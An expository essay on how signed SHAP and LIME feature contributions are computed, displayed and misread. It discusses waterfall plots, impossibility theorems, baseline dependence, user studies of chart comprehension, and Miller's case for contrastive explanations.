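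In a waterfall plot, each bar starts where the previous one ended. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, a paper about a software package for interpreting models, define the plot as a series of running totals. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) explains that the features are ordered by the size of their contributions, regardless of sign. With the smallest contribution at the bottom, the apartment's plot would start at $890,000. A blue bar for the area would run left to $816,000, and a red bar for the bathrooms would then run right to $1,516,000.

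The sign of a bar gives the direction of a feature's contribution, which can differ from the sign of the prediction. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) shows a waterfall plot from an income model like the one in SHAP's documentation. The prediction for one person is −6.75 in log-odds, or a probability of about 0.1 percent. The amount of capital gains tax paid makes by far the largest negative contribution. Negative log-odds mean only that the probability is below one half. If the average prediction were lower than −6.75, the contributions would add up to a positive number.

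Waterfall plots also need a single output. In a model with several output classes, such as types of disease, each feature has a separate contribution for each class and may raise the score for one disease while lowering it for another. A red or blue bar is therefore hard to interpret unless the chart names the class. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering* proposes drawing the path in several dimensions and showing it for two classes at a time.

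A force plot shows the same contributions in a single horizontal bar, with red, positive sections to the left of the predicted value and blue, negative ones to the right. For the apartment, a red section would run from $816,000 to the prediction of $1,516,000, and a blue one from there to $1,590,000. This makes it easy to compare the total upward and downward contributions, while a waterfall plot makes the running total easier to follow.

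### Importance scores without signs

Many tools show how important each feature is but not whether it raises or lowers predictions. Lundberg and colleagues describe three common measures of importance for models built from decision trees. Gain is the total reduction in error from the points where the trees split the data by a given feature. Split count is the number of those points. Permutation importance is the increase in the model's error when someone shuffles the feature's values among the cases. In a model of apartment prices, the number of bathrooms could score highly on all three measures whether extra bathrooms raised or lowered the predicted price.

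A tool can also use SHAP values to rank features without regard to sign, by averaging the absolute values of each feature's contributions over all cases. Averaging the signed values would often hide an important feature, because positive and negative contributions cancel out. In a linear model with the average prediction as its baseline, apartments with more bathrooms than average get positive contributions for that feature and those with fewer get negative ones. These contributions average exactly zero, however much the model relies on bathrooms.

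Lundberg and colleagues recommend this unsigned average over gain and split count, two measures that can rank features inconsistently. This further suggests that they did not think every attribution method needs signs. Whether a display needs them depends on its purpose. A developer deciding which features to collect may need only the ranking, while the apartment's seller also needs the signs.

The same paper introduces the SHAP summary plot, which shows signed contributions for a whole data set. Each person has one dot in each feature's row. The dot's horizontal position shows the signed contribution, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low. Lundberg and colleagues drew one for a model that predicts the risk of death over 20 years, using health data on 9,932 people. Blood pressure made a large difference only for the minority in whom it was high. For many measurements,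 the dots extended far to the right but not to the left, which means that extreme values could raise a person's predicted risk far more than they could lower it.

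## What the sign of a contribution does not show

The blue bar for area in the apartment's chart means that the floor area lowered the predicted price by $74,000 compared with the ordinary apartment. The formula adds $1,000 for every extra square foot, so a smaller apartment would get a lower price, but the seller could easily take the bar to mean the opposite. People may also take a sign to show that a feature mattered for this prediction, that it caused the outcome in the world, or that any sound method would give the same answer. All of these readings can be wrong even when the software has calculated the contributions exactly.

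### Direction of effect

The direction of effect is whether the prediction would rise or fall if the feature's value increased, which is the sign of the model's slope at the case. A contribution also depends on the baseline. If the reference apartment had 600 square feet instead of 800, the area's contribution would be 1,000 × (726 − 600), or +$126,000. The bar would turn from blue to red even though the apartment and the model stayed the same.

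*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a curved model, g(x) = x₁ − x₂². Suppose that g predicts a driver's risk, so that a lower score means cheaper insurance, and that a customer has x₂ = 4. The model adds two separate terms, so the Shapley value of the second feature is its term, −16, minus that term's average over all customers. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5, that average is −13 and the Shapley value is −3. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is −28 and the Shapley value is +12. In both cases the slope at x₂ = 4 is −8, so a small increase in x₂ would lower the customer's score.

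A customer who sees a contribution of +12 may decide that x₂ is making the insurance expensive and try to reduce x₂. But reducing x₂ from 4 to 3 would raise the score by 7, while increasing it to 5 would lower the score by 9.

| Feature and its value | Baseline | Contribution | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area, 726 square feet | 800 square feet | −74,000 | +1,000 |
| Area, 726 square feet | 600 square feet | +126,000 | +1,000 |
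| x₂ = 4, in x₁ − x₂² | spread evenly from 2 to 5 | −3 | −8 |
| x₂ = 4, in x₁ − x₂² | spread evenly from 2 to 8 | +12 | −8 |

LIME's coefficients approximate slopes. If LIME fitted its linear model directly to square feet, the coefficient for area would be about +1,000. A LIME chart and a SHAP chart of the same apartment would then show opposite signs for area, and both would be correct.

A slope is a better guide to action than a contribution, but only for small changes. In another example from Vo and colleagues, an insurer's model gives a score of x², and a customer has x = 5. The insurer discloses the tangent to the curve at that point. According to the tangent, reducing x to 2 would cut the score by 30, so the customer accepts a cost of 27 to do it. The score falls by only 21, so the customer ends up worse off.

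### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a feature's contribution does not in general show the direction of its effect. The main theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness, which is another name for local accuracy, and linearity. Linearity means that when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope with respect to a feature along a straight line from the baseline to the case and multiplies the average by the change in that feature.

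The theorem also has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its value in the case, and the baseline must include at least one training example or other value outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

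Suppose that a user must decide from a feature's contribution alone whether the model rises or falls near the case. Call the user's lowest chance of recognising a rising model the sensitivity, and the lowest chance of recognising a falling one the specificity. Under the two conditions,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves ½ + ½, so no rule for reading contributions comes with a better guarantee than guessing.

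The proof relies on the baseline. In a model with one feature, the contribution is f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Changing f far from x while leaving it unchanged near x changes this average and can give the contribution any value. A model that rises near x and one that falls near x can therefore have the same contribution. For the same reason, a contribution of zero does not show that the model is insensitive to a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that inferred insensitivity to eligibility criteria from Shapley values close to zero.

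The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not imply that signs mislead half the time in practice. A user may also know something besides the contribution, for example that the model is linear or that its predictions never fall as income rises.

Bilodeau and colleagues also look at how often the contribution and the slope have different signs in a simple class of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution and the case being explained is x = 1. They state that the signs differ with a probability between 25 and 50 percent whenever the baseline average of xⁿ lies between ½ and 1. This claim needs a further condition, such as a baseline in which x averages zero. With n = 2 and a single reference case at x = 0.75, the stated requirement is met, but the signs differ for only about 2.5 percent of models.

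The result holds with the extra condition. If n = 2 and the baseline consists equally of x = −0.8 and x = 0.8, the contribution and the slope have opposite signs for about 31 percent of models. For x² − x, one of these models, the contribution is −0.64 and the slope is +1. The curve falls until x = ½ and then rises, so the model's output for the case can be below the baseline average even where the curve is rising.

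Experiments with trained models give similar results. Bilodeau and colleagues used eight standard data sets of tables and images, trained ten neural networks on each, and explained 20 test cases per network. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether the average prediction was higher when the feature was above its original value or below it. Contributions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted this little better than chance. LIME and methods based on slopes could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to chance on images.

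### Relevance to the prediction

A non-zero contribution does not always mean that the feature helped decide the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives the example of a model with three features, each 0 or 1. The model returns the value of feature 2 if feature 1 is 1, and the value of feature 3 otherwise. For the case (1, 0, 1), it returns the value of feature 2, which is 0. Feature 3 plays no part in this prediction but still has a non-zero contribution.

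If all eight combinations of values are equally common, the Shapley values for this case are −¼, −⅜ and +⅛. Feature 3 gets +⅛ because learning that it is 1 raises the average output when feature 1 is still unknown. A reader of the chart would probably think that feature 3 counted towards an output of 1 and that the others outweighed it.

Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. Here the only such set consists of features 1 and 2, so feature 3 is irrelevant, though it can still matter in other cases.

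An irrelevant feature can get the largest contribution. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a decision tree that returns 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of three other features is 1. When all four features are 0, the tree returns 0. Changing any one of the other three would change the output to 1, but changing only feature 1 would leave it at 0. Yet feature 1 has a Shapley value of +0.17, and the others have −0.12 each.

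Marques-Silva and Huang argue that the sign of a contribution does not reliably show whether a feature is relevant. In this example, the three features that keep the output at 0 have negative contributions and feature 1 has a positive one, but they say feature 1 plays no role in either setting the prediction to 0 or changing it to 1. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 55 percent of them, at least one case had an irrelevant feature and a relevant one with the same sign.

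In these percentages, a function counts as affected if any of its 16 cases is affected. The figures are lower for individual cases. About 75 percent of cases had an irrelevant feature with a non-zero value, about 10 percent had an irrelevant feature that outranked a relevant one, and 0.16 percent had an irrelevant feature ranked first. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such functions exist for any larger number of features. Neither result shows how common the problem is in models trained on real data.

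In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values in explanation "fundamentally flawed". Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) narrow this criticism in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, where they blame the value function that SHAP uses, not Shapley's formula. In their example, the value of feature 1 alone guarantees the prediction, but feature 1 scores 0 because its positive and negative marginal contributions cancel. The two irrelevant features score 0.083 and −0.5.

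Létoffé and colleagues propose a value function based on whether the known features guarantee the prediction. If the value is 1 when they do and 0 otherwise, learning another feature can never lower it, so no score can be negative. This could be a drawback for users who want signed contributions.

A defender of SHAP can reply that its values are meant to describe how the average prediction changes as features become known, not to identify sufficient features. In the first example, feature 3 does change that average. I find this reply convincing as a defence of the mathematics, but not of a chart whose reader wants to know which features determined a particular prediction.

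### Causes in the world

In a model that predicts fire damage, the number of fire engines might have a large positive contribution, because bigger fires bring more engines. Sending fewer engines would not reduce the damage. The contribution could describe the model accurately and still have the wrong sign for the engines' effect on the damage.

Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods measure associations, which can be read as causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. In the apartment model, bathrooms contribute +$700,000. To read this as the effect of adding two bathrooms, the seller would have to assume that the formula has the right form and that no missing factor, such as building quality, affects both the number of bathrooms and the price. The seller would also have to consider side effects. A new bathroom may take space from a bedroom, and the formula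 does not include bedrooms.

A method called "interventional" does not necessarily account for causal links between features, because researchers use the word in two ways. Sarpong and Commey use it to mean that the software sets some of the model's inputs to reference values, regardless of how the features are linked in the world. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, uses it for a baseline in which setting one feature also changes the features it affects. That baseline requires knowledge of the causal structure, which Lu describes as hard to obtain.

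### Correlated features and the choice of Shapley value

Two tools can both calculate exact Shapley values for the same prediction and still give a feature different signs, because they use different value functions. One may take missing values from a reference case, while the other uses SHAP's original definition, the average prediction for cases that share the known values. According to Sarpong and Commey, this conditional version matches a third version, which draws missing values from the whole data set, only when the features are independent.

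Sundararajan and Najmi show that the conditional version can give a contribution to a feature the model never uses. Their example is a model that returns y² and ignores x. Nearly all cases have x = 1 and a y of 1 or 2, but one rare case has x = 5 and y = 5. Its prediction is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Knowing that x is 5 identifies the case, so whichever feature is added first gets the whole difference of 22.5, and each feature has a Shapley value of 11.25. If the method used a single reference case instead, x would get zero.

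Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same thing with real data when they trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features. The conditional version gave non-zero contributions to the other seven. In the apartment model, which has no term for bedrooms, having one bedroom would probably get a negative contribution, because one-bedroom apartments tend to be smaller and have fewer bathrooms. These contributions do not violate the null player axiom, which applies to the value function, not the model.

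If none of a case's feature values occurs anywhere else in the data, any one of them identifies the case, so all the features get equal contributions with the same sign, whatever the model does with them. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data produced this result. Averaging over similar cases instead of identical ones reduces the problem, but they found no clear way to decide how similar the cases should be.

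Neither version is right for every purpose. The conditional version can give an applicant's sex a contribution merely because sex is correlated with income, which would mislead a bank checking whether its model uses sex directly. But using a single reference case can create combinations of values that never occur, such as July in winter, and the model's predictions for them may mean little.

### How often tools disagree about signs

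Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Nineteen said the sign of a contribution was critical information. These interviews are better evidence than FINCH's cited sources that data scientists value signs, although the participants were describing tools they already had. Twenty-one had seen explanations of the same prediction disagree in some way.

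One participant recalled a loan denial for which one explanation gave bankruptcy a positive contribution and another gave it a negative one. The participant would trust the model's prediction given the first explanation but not the second. That may be the wrong conclusion, because if one method measured a slope and the other a difference from a baseline, the conflict might not be evidence about the model.

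Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods. Their measure of sign agreement is the share of top features that appear in both explanations with the same sign. If two lists of five features have four in common, and three of those have matching signs, the score is 0.6. The score can therefore be low because the lists contain different features, even if every shared feature has the same sign in both.

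For images, LIME and a version of SHAP had an average feature agreement of 0.95 and a sign agreement of 0.92, so the signs matched for about 97 percent of the image regions that both methods ranked highly. Agreement was much lower for a model that classified news articles. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank and sign.

On tabular data, plain gradients, which are slopes, consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over slightly altered copies of the case. Integrated Gradients also consistently agreed with a method that multiplies each slope by the feature's value. The two pairs agreed poorly with each other. One would expect this if much of the disagreement came from measuring different quantities, since a slope and a slope multiplied by a change can easily have opposite signs.

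Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, participants either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### How global rankings lose the sign

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers who had experience with explanation tools. All ten used global rankings by average absolute contribution in their work, and these rankings discard the signs. The developers used the rankings to check whether a model relied on sensible features, to choose features for closer study, and to describe the model to other people. None of these uses strictly requires a sign, but someone told only that age is the most important feature may guess the direction of its effect.

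The average also doesn't show how much contributions vary from person to person. In a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, Okeson and colleagues found that capital gains ranked third by average but were among the three largest contributions for only 20 percent of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average but were in the top three for 34 percent. Capital losses ranked eighth by average, but a few extreme cases put them second by range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest contributions.

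Okeson and colleagues showed seven of the developers several rankings side by side, including one by range. They became less sure that they understood the model, which was the intended effect, but they worried about the extra time. None of the alternative rankings shows the sign of a contribution, since a range of $20,000 could run from −$20,000 to zero or from zero to +$20,000.

A plot of contributions against feature values shows whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the prediction. For the apartment model, the dots for area would rise steadily from negative contributions for small apartments to positive ones for large apartments. The seller would see that more space raises the predicted price, even though the dot for this apartment lies below zero.

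### What a sign does show

When the baseline is a single reference case, a positive Shapley value means that switching the feature from its reference value to its actual value raised the output on average, across all the orders in which the features could switch. In the conditional version, it means that learning the feature's value raised the expected prediction on average across all orders. The sign has no meaning without the baseline, so a chart should include the baseline and how the tool fills in missing features.

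The order makes no difference for the apartment, so the seller can read −$74,000 to mean that the predicted price would be $74,000 higher if the apartment had 800 square feet, like the ordinary apartment, and everything else stayed the same.

A user can find out whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the prediction by changing the feature and running the model again. With 100 more square feet, the apartment's predicted price rises from $1,516,000 to $1,616,000. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly in this way over inferring the direction from the contributions. An ICE plot shows the model's predictions across a range of values for the feature.

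## How well people read signed contributions

A signed bar is useful only if people read it as what the method measured and do not mistake the sign of a contribution for the direction of effect. Researchers have tested several kinds of chart to see whether people make this mistake. Most of the tests use questions with right and wrong answers, because people are poor judges of their own understanding. In the surveys reported in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, the correlation between how well participants thought they understood a chart and how well they scored was only 0.33.

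### Bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots

In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared the three charts that SHAP users see most often. They trained a model to predict house prices in Boston from 12 features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms, and used SHAP to explain its predictions for two houses. Each participant saw two of the three chart types, one for each house, and answered nine questions about each chart. The researchers recruited people online who had at least a bachelor's degree and excluded those who failed attention checks, which left 267 participants in the first study and 279 in a follow-up.

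Two of the nine questions tested basic understanding, such as whether a feature was among the three most important contributors to the price. Four were about positive and negative impact, and three were about additivity, for example the combined effect of two features on the price.

Participants did much better on the basic questions than on the rest. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model imply that a typical participant with a bar chart would get about 87 percent of the basic questions right, compared with 44 percent of those about positive and negative impact and 49 percent of those about additivity.

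The score for the four questions about positive and negative impact depends on two skills, reading the sign of a bar and noticing when the chart does not contain the answer. It therefore does not show that more than half of people misread the sign. Two of the questions asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, which Shapley values alone cannot show, yet 91 percent of participants expected the price to rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that many relied on common sense, for instance that more crime must make a house cheaper.

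Participants in the first study did worst with force plots. By the same calculation, a typical participant with a force plot would get about 77 percent of the basic questions right. Participants also took longer over those questions and rated the force plot as less informative than the bar chart. But the gap appeared mainly when they saw the force plot first. Those who had already worked with one of the other charts did about as well with the force plot as with the others. On the questions about positive and negative impact, participants did equally well with the force plot and the bar chart, averaged over both presentation orders, so the force plot's weakness had little to do with reading signs.

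For the first house, people did no better with waterfall plots than with bar charts, even on the additivity questions, although the running total in a waterfall plot is meant to show how contributions add up. For the second house, they did slightly better with waterfall plots.

Collaris and colleagues ran a follow-up study to check whether odd design choices had affected the scores. They redrew the waterfall plot to run from top to bottom and the force plot to show positive contributions on the right. The scores hardly changed. The force plot's disadvantage looked smaller, but the evidence for this was weak. A new group of people read the redrawn charts, so small differences between the two studies could come from the participants. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend the plain bar chart because none of the more elaborate charts clearly did better.

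In the combined data, people who reported knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower.

*Your Model Is Unfair* reports a similar ranking from a different task. In six surveys, 438 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning, looked at a model's recommendations on loan applications. They were asked whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which factors pushed the model towards yes or no. The average comprehension scores were 41.2 for a LIME chart, 39.7 for a waterfall plot, 38.7 for a force plot and 36.3 for a table of contributions. All four displays showed the same contributions, so the differences come from the layout. The LIME display also has a bar showing the model's probability for each outcome, which participants said they found helpful.

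Two displays without signed contributions scored far lower. If-then rules scored 23.0, and a display that drew a curve for each feature, like an ICE plot for a single applicant, scored 23.9. When the researchers let users point at these curves to see the model's output and the signed contribution, comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations.

This is good evidence that people find a contribution more easily when the display shows it explicitly. But the test covered only things that contributions show directly, so it does not establish that curves are worse explanations. If the researchers had asked what would happen to an applicant who worked longer hours, people would probably have done better with the curves.

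### When a sign becomes advice

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, distinguished between reading a sign and drawing conclusions from it. They interviewed nine people who had applied for credit cards but had no training in machine learning. The interviewees looked at a chart of SHAP contributions, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves, each explaining the score that a model gave to Alex, an applicant for a higher credit limit.

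For each explanation, the researchers asked which three features had affected Alex's score most, whether a certain feature had contributed positively or negatively, whether the score would rise if that feature increased, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. None of the three explanations contains the answers to all four questions.

All nine interviewees correctly read the ranking of the features and the sign of each contribution from the SHAP chart. But four of them also inferred from the sign and size of a contribution how the score would respond if the feature changed, which the chart does not show. One said of three features with negative contributions that "their values were low and we need to increase them".

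Such a mistake can go unnoticed in the apartment example. The seller would see the negative bar for area and conclude that the apartment needs more space. More space does raise the price in this model, so the seller would be right by luck. In a loan model where debt lowers the score, an applicant who read a negative bar for debt the same way would conclude that they should borrow more. Common sense would probably prevent the mistake with debt, but not with an unfamiliar feature.

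The interviewees made similar mistakes with the other explanations. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important to the original score. All nine tried to rank the features by the slope or shape of their ICE curves. Replacing signed contributions with another display would therefore lead people to different wrong conclusions.

Xuan and colleagues call these explanations leaky. The term comes from software engineering, where an abstraction leaks if programmers need to know the details it was supposed to hide. An explanation leaks when a person can't tell whether a conclusion is valid without knowing something the explanation leaves out. A SHAP chart doesn't show that each bar is a difference from a baseline, averaged over many orders of adding features. People don't need this detail to see what lowered Alex's score, but they do need it to work out what Alex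 should change, and the interviewees tended to make their own assumptions instead.

More explanations did not reliably help. When the interviewees saw all three side by side, they had the information to answer every question, but many stuck with the display they liked best. One had ranked the features using the ICE curves and, when the SHAP chart seemed to agree, took that as proof that the method was sound. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not solve the problem either, because it never told people that their earlier reasoning was wrong. These results come from nine interviewees, so they illustrate the mistakes people make but can't be used to estimate how common those mistakes are.

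### Telling people what a chart cannot show

Xuan and colleagues then built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that corrects the user before answering. When someone looking at a SHAP chart asks what would happen if a feature increased, the chatbot first explains why the chart does not show this, then supplies an explanation that does, such as an ICE curve.

An online study tested the chatbot with 316 people, half of whom saw SHAP contributions and half ICE curves. Each half had three groups. The first got the chart with a brief note on what it shows. The second could also question a version of the chatbot that only stated the chart's limits, and the third could question the full version. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two practice applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, with a chart for each but no chatbot. The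 chart contained the answers to four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

The results for SHAP contributions, as percentages of correct answers, were:

| Support during practice | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart and brief note | 67.6 | 28.7 | 49.3 |
| Chatbot that states the chart's limits | 79.2 | 49.7 | 61.5 |
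| Chatbot that also supplies a fitting explanation | 80.4 | 65.7 | 76.0 |

The overall averages in the first and last rows are inconsistent with the other figures. With four answerable and six unanswerable questions, those averages should be about 44.3 and 71.6 percent. The improvement is about 27 points either way, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion.

People who had only the chart and the note answered about two thirds of the answerable questions correctly, but gave answers the chart could not support to more than 70 percent of the unanswerable ones. Stating the limits helped with both kinds of question. Adding a suitable explanation made no significant difference to the answerable questions but helped people recognise the unanswerable ones. Results for ICE curves were similar. Correct responses to unanswerable questions rose from 16.4 percent to 34.3 percent when the limits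 were stated, and to 60.6 percent when an explanation was added.

The people with a chatbot also improved on the answerable questions, where their scores should have dropped if the chatbots had simply taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often. However, they spent about six minutes longer on the study and had practised asking questions, so some of the improvement may come from the extra practice. The researchers tested people immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasts.

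The online study did not test a chatbot that gave suitable explanations without stating the chart's limits. The evidence that such explanations alone are not enough comes only from the nine interviews, in which participants had already formed misconceptions before the chatbot appeared.

People who had only heard about the SHAP chart's limits rated it as less detailed than people who had heard nothing about them, so a company that wants its explanations to look complete has some reason not to mention what they leave out. The full version of the chatbot removed this difference in ratings.

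Of the questions that people typed, 77.5 percent were about something outside the scope of the chart on the screen. The researchers used a language model to sort the questions, so this count may include errors. For SHAP contributions, the most common out-of-scope questions were about what the applicant could change.

### Language models that put attributions into words

The Explanation Navigator is also a test of explanations worded by a language model. The language model works out what the user wants to know and compares it with a written description of each method's purpose, workings and limits. Ordinary programs then calculate the contributions or curves, so the language model does not have to invent numbers. The model then writes the reply in everyday language.

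This division of labour seems sensible, since a fluent sentence such as "area reduced the price" can mislead a reader in the same way as a blue bar. However, the study cannot show that conversation is necessary, because no group got a fixed note about what the chart does not show. The note given to the group without a chatbot only explained what the chart shows. A sentence under the SHAP chart saying that a negative bar does not mean a higher value would lower the score might have much of the same effect with far less effort.

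### Data scientists

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use either SHAP or a tool for models that add up a separate curve for each feature. The model used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the charts showed a spike in predicted income at 38.

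Only four of the 11 participants noticed that something was wrong. One of the others said that an age of 38 had the highest positive influence on income and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". This participant read the sign correctly but accepted an absurd result because it was on a chart. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six kinds of problem. Another participant asked whether judging the size of a contribution on a force plot required "some sort of calipers".

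Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, asking them to describe in their own words what the charts' axes meant. For charts of single predictions, 5.6 percent described the score axis accurately and another 16.4 percent gave a correct but incomplete description. More than half did not understand the axis at all, and many of these thought the scores were the model's predictions, so they could not have known what a contribution's sign referred to. These figures do not mean that 94 percent would get a sign wrong, because describing an axis is harder than reading a bar and the figures combine the users of both tools.

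In the survey, the researchers also showed about half of the participants misleading charts, with the feature names swapped so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it.

Part of the confusion is between slopes and contributions. Dennis Collaris and Hilde Weerts, who studied data scientists' expectations in 2022, discuss it in *Data scientists don't always ask questions persistently enough*, an article in the university news outlet Cursor. Many of the data scientists they interviewed had expectations that did not match the methods, and some expected a single score to measure both slope and contribution. The article gives no figures for how common each misunderstanding was.

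In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found the same uncertainty when they observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists using SHAP to explore a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic. One expert said of a SHAP value, "I'm not sure if minus 0.86 is actually a slope". A novice recalled a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive than women. Women survived at a much higher rate, so this participant had probably reversed the sign.

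At the end, the participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. The novices averaged 80.9 percent and the experts 74.2 percent. The groups were so small and the scores so varied that the gap could easily be due to chance, but the results do suggest that expertise gives no great advantage in reading the charts. Both groups were very confident, rating their confidence at about 6 out of 7 on average.

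The two groups differed more in how they used SHAP. The novices kept going back to the plots and tended to treat them as the truth. The experts skimmed them, checked their hunches with their own code, and in several cases blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model. "Expert" is relative here, because all the participants were aged 21 to 30 and the researchers sorted them mainly by a test of AI literacy.

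Asking users whether they are satisfied is a poor substitute for measuring how well they read signed contributions. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) asked ten novices and ten experts to produce and analyse explanations with a tool that requires no programming. Sixteen of the 20 completed the SHAP task, and most rated the explanations as useful and accurate. Novices tended to be more positive than experts. The completed tasks showed that people could operate the tool, but the researchers did not report whether anyone had mistaken a contribution for a slope.

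### Whether signed charts meet the request

Tools already display what raised a prediction separately from what lowered it, as users ask. A plain bar chart does this as well as anything more elaborate, and printing the value next to the bar probably helps.

Whether people read the contributions correctly is harder to judge, because few tests measure understanding of the sign alone. All nine credit-card applicants read the sign correctly. In the online study, people without a chatbot got two thirds of the answerable questions right, but those questions covered rankings as well as signs. Most people therefore seem able to tell which features counted for and against a prediction, but far fewer realise that they can't work out from this what to change. A tool maker could reduce the problem by answering the user's next question beside the bar, such as how the predicted price would change if the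 apartment were larger.

There is much less evidence about whether people use signed contributions correctly. None of these experiments compared a signed chart with the same chart without signs, or measured whether signs led to better decisions. The closest is the experiment in *Your Model Is Unfair* that added contributions to the curves. People who could see the contributions were somewhat more likely to perceive bias and trusted the model a little less, which was right because the model favoured men. But the experiment also added the model's output and the size of each contribution, so the improvement may not be due to the signs. Participants also only gave ratings and did not have to decide whether anyone should get a loan.

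## Miller's argument that people want contrastive explanations

The buyer in the apartment example wants to know why the model prices the three-bathroom apartment at $1,516,000 rather than $890,000, the price of the ordinary one. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tim Miller argues that requests for explanation usually have this form and that tools should answer them accordingly. He bases the argument on a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The survey is about everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened, and it covers scientific explanation of general laws only where that helps.

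Miller complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, had checked the reading list of a workshop on the subject. Only one of the 17 relevant papers used a method based on research into how people explain things. The list was short, and they present it as an illustration rather than a measurement.

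### The four findings

The survey's first finding is that explanations are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened rather than another. Explanations are also selected, because people name only one or two of what may be countless causes. For example, people attribute the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger to its faulty seals rather than to the oxygen in the atmosphere, partly because oxygen is present at every launch.

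Explanations are also social, because people fit them to what the listener already knows. Miller describes an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew either about George or about the circumstances of the fight. Participants chose causes they thought the listener did not know.

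People find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Miller imagines a student who asks a teacher why they got only 50 percent in an exam. Telling the student that most people scored around 50 percent does not help, because it leaves out what caused this student's mark.

### The argument for contrast

Miller's case for contrastive tools has four premises:

1. A why-question has a foil, an alternative that the person asking has in mind, even if they do not mention it.
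2. A good answer cites a difference between the foil and the fact, which is what actually happened.
3. A complete account of the causes burdens the listener.
4. People expect machines to explain things as people do.

If all this is right, a tool should find out or guess the user's foil and cite the difference.

The idea that why-questions have foils comes from the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Alan Garfinkel. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, retells Garfinkel's story of the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly. Van Fraassen concluded that such a question is incomplete until the alternatives are clear.

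The second premise rests on what the philosopher Peter Lipton called the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must name a cause of P that had no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton applies this condition to the philosopher David Lewis's visit to Monash University in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford, but only if Oxford did not invite him too.

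In a simpler example from Miller, Elizabeth opens the door and someone asks why. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed. If the foil is turning on the air conditioning, that answer doesn't explain her choice, because being hot is a reason to do either. A better answer might be that the air conditioning was broken. If the question is why Elizabeth, rather than Michael, opened the door, the answer might be that she was sitting closer to it. The fact is the same each time, but the foil determines which cause is worth mentioning.

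A foil is an alternative outcome, such as the door staying closed. It is easy to confuse with an imagined change to the cause, such as Elizabeth not being hot. A counterfactual explanation of a model's prediction involves both, since it changes the input to reach a different output.

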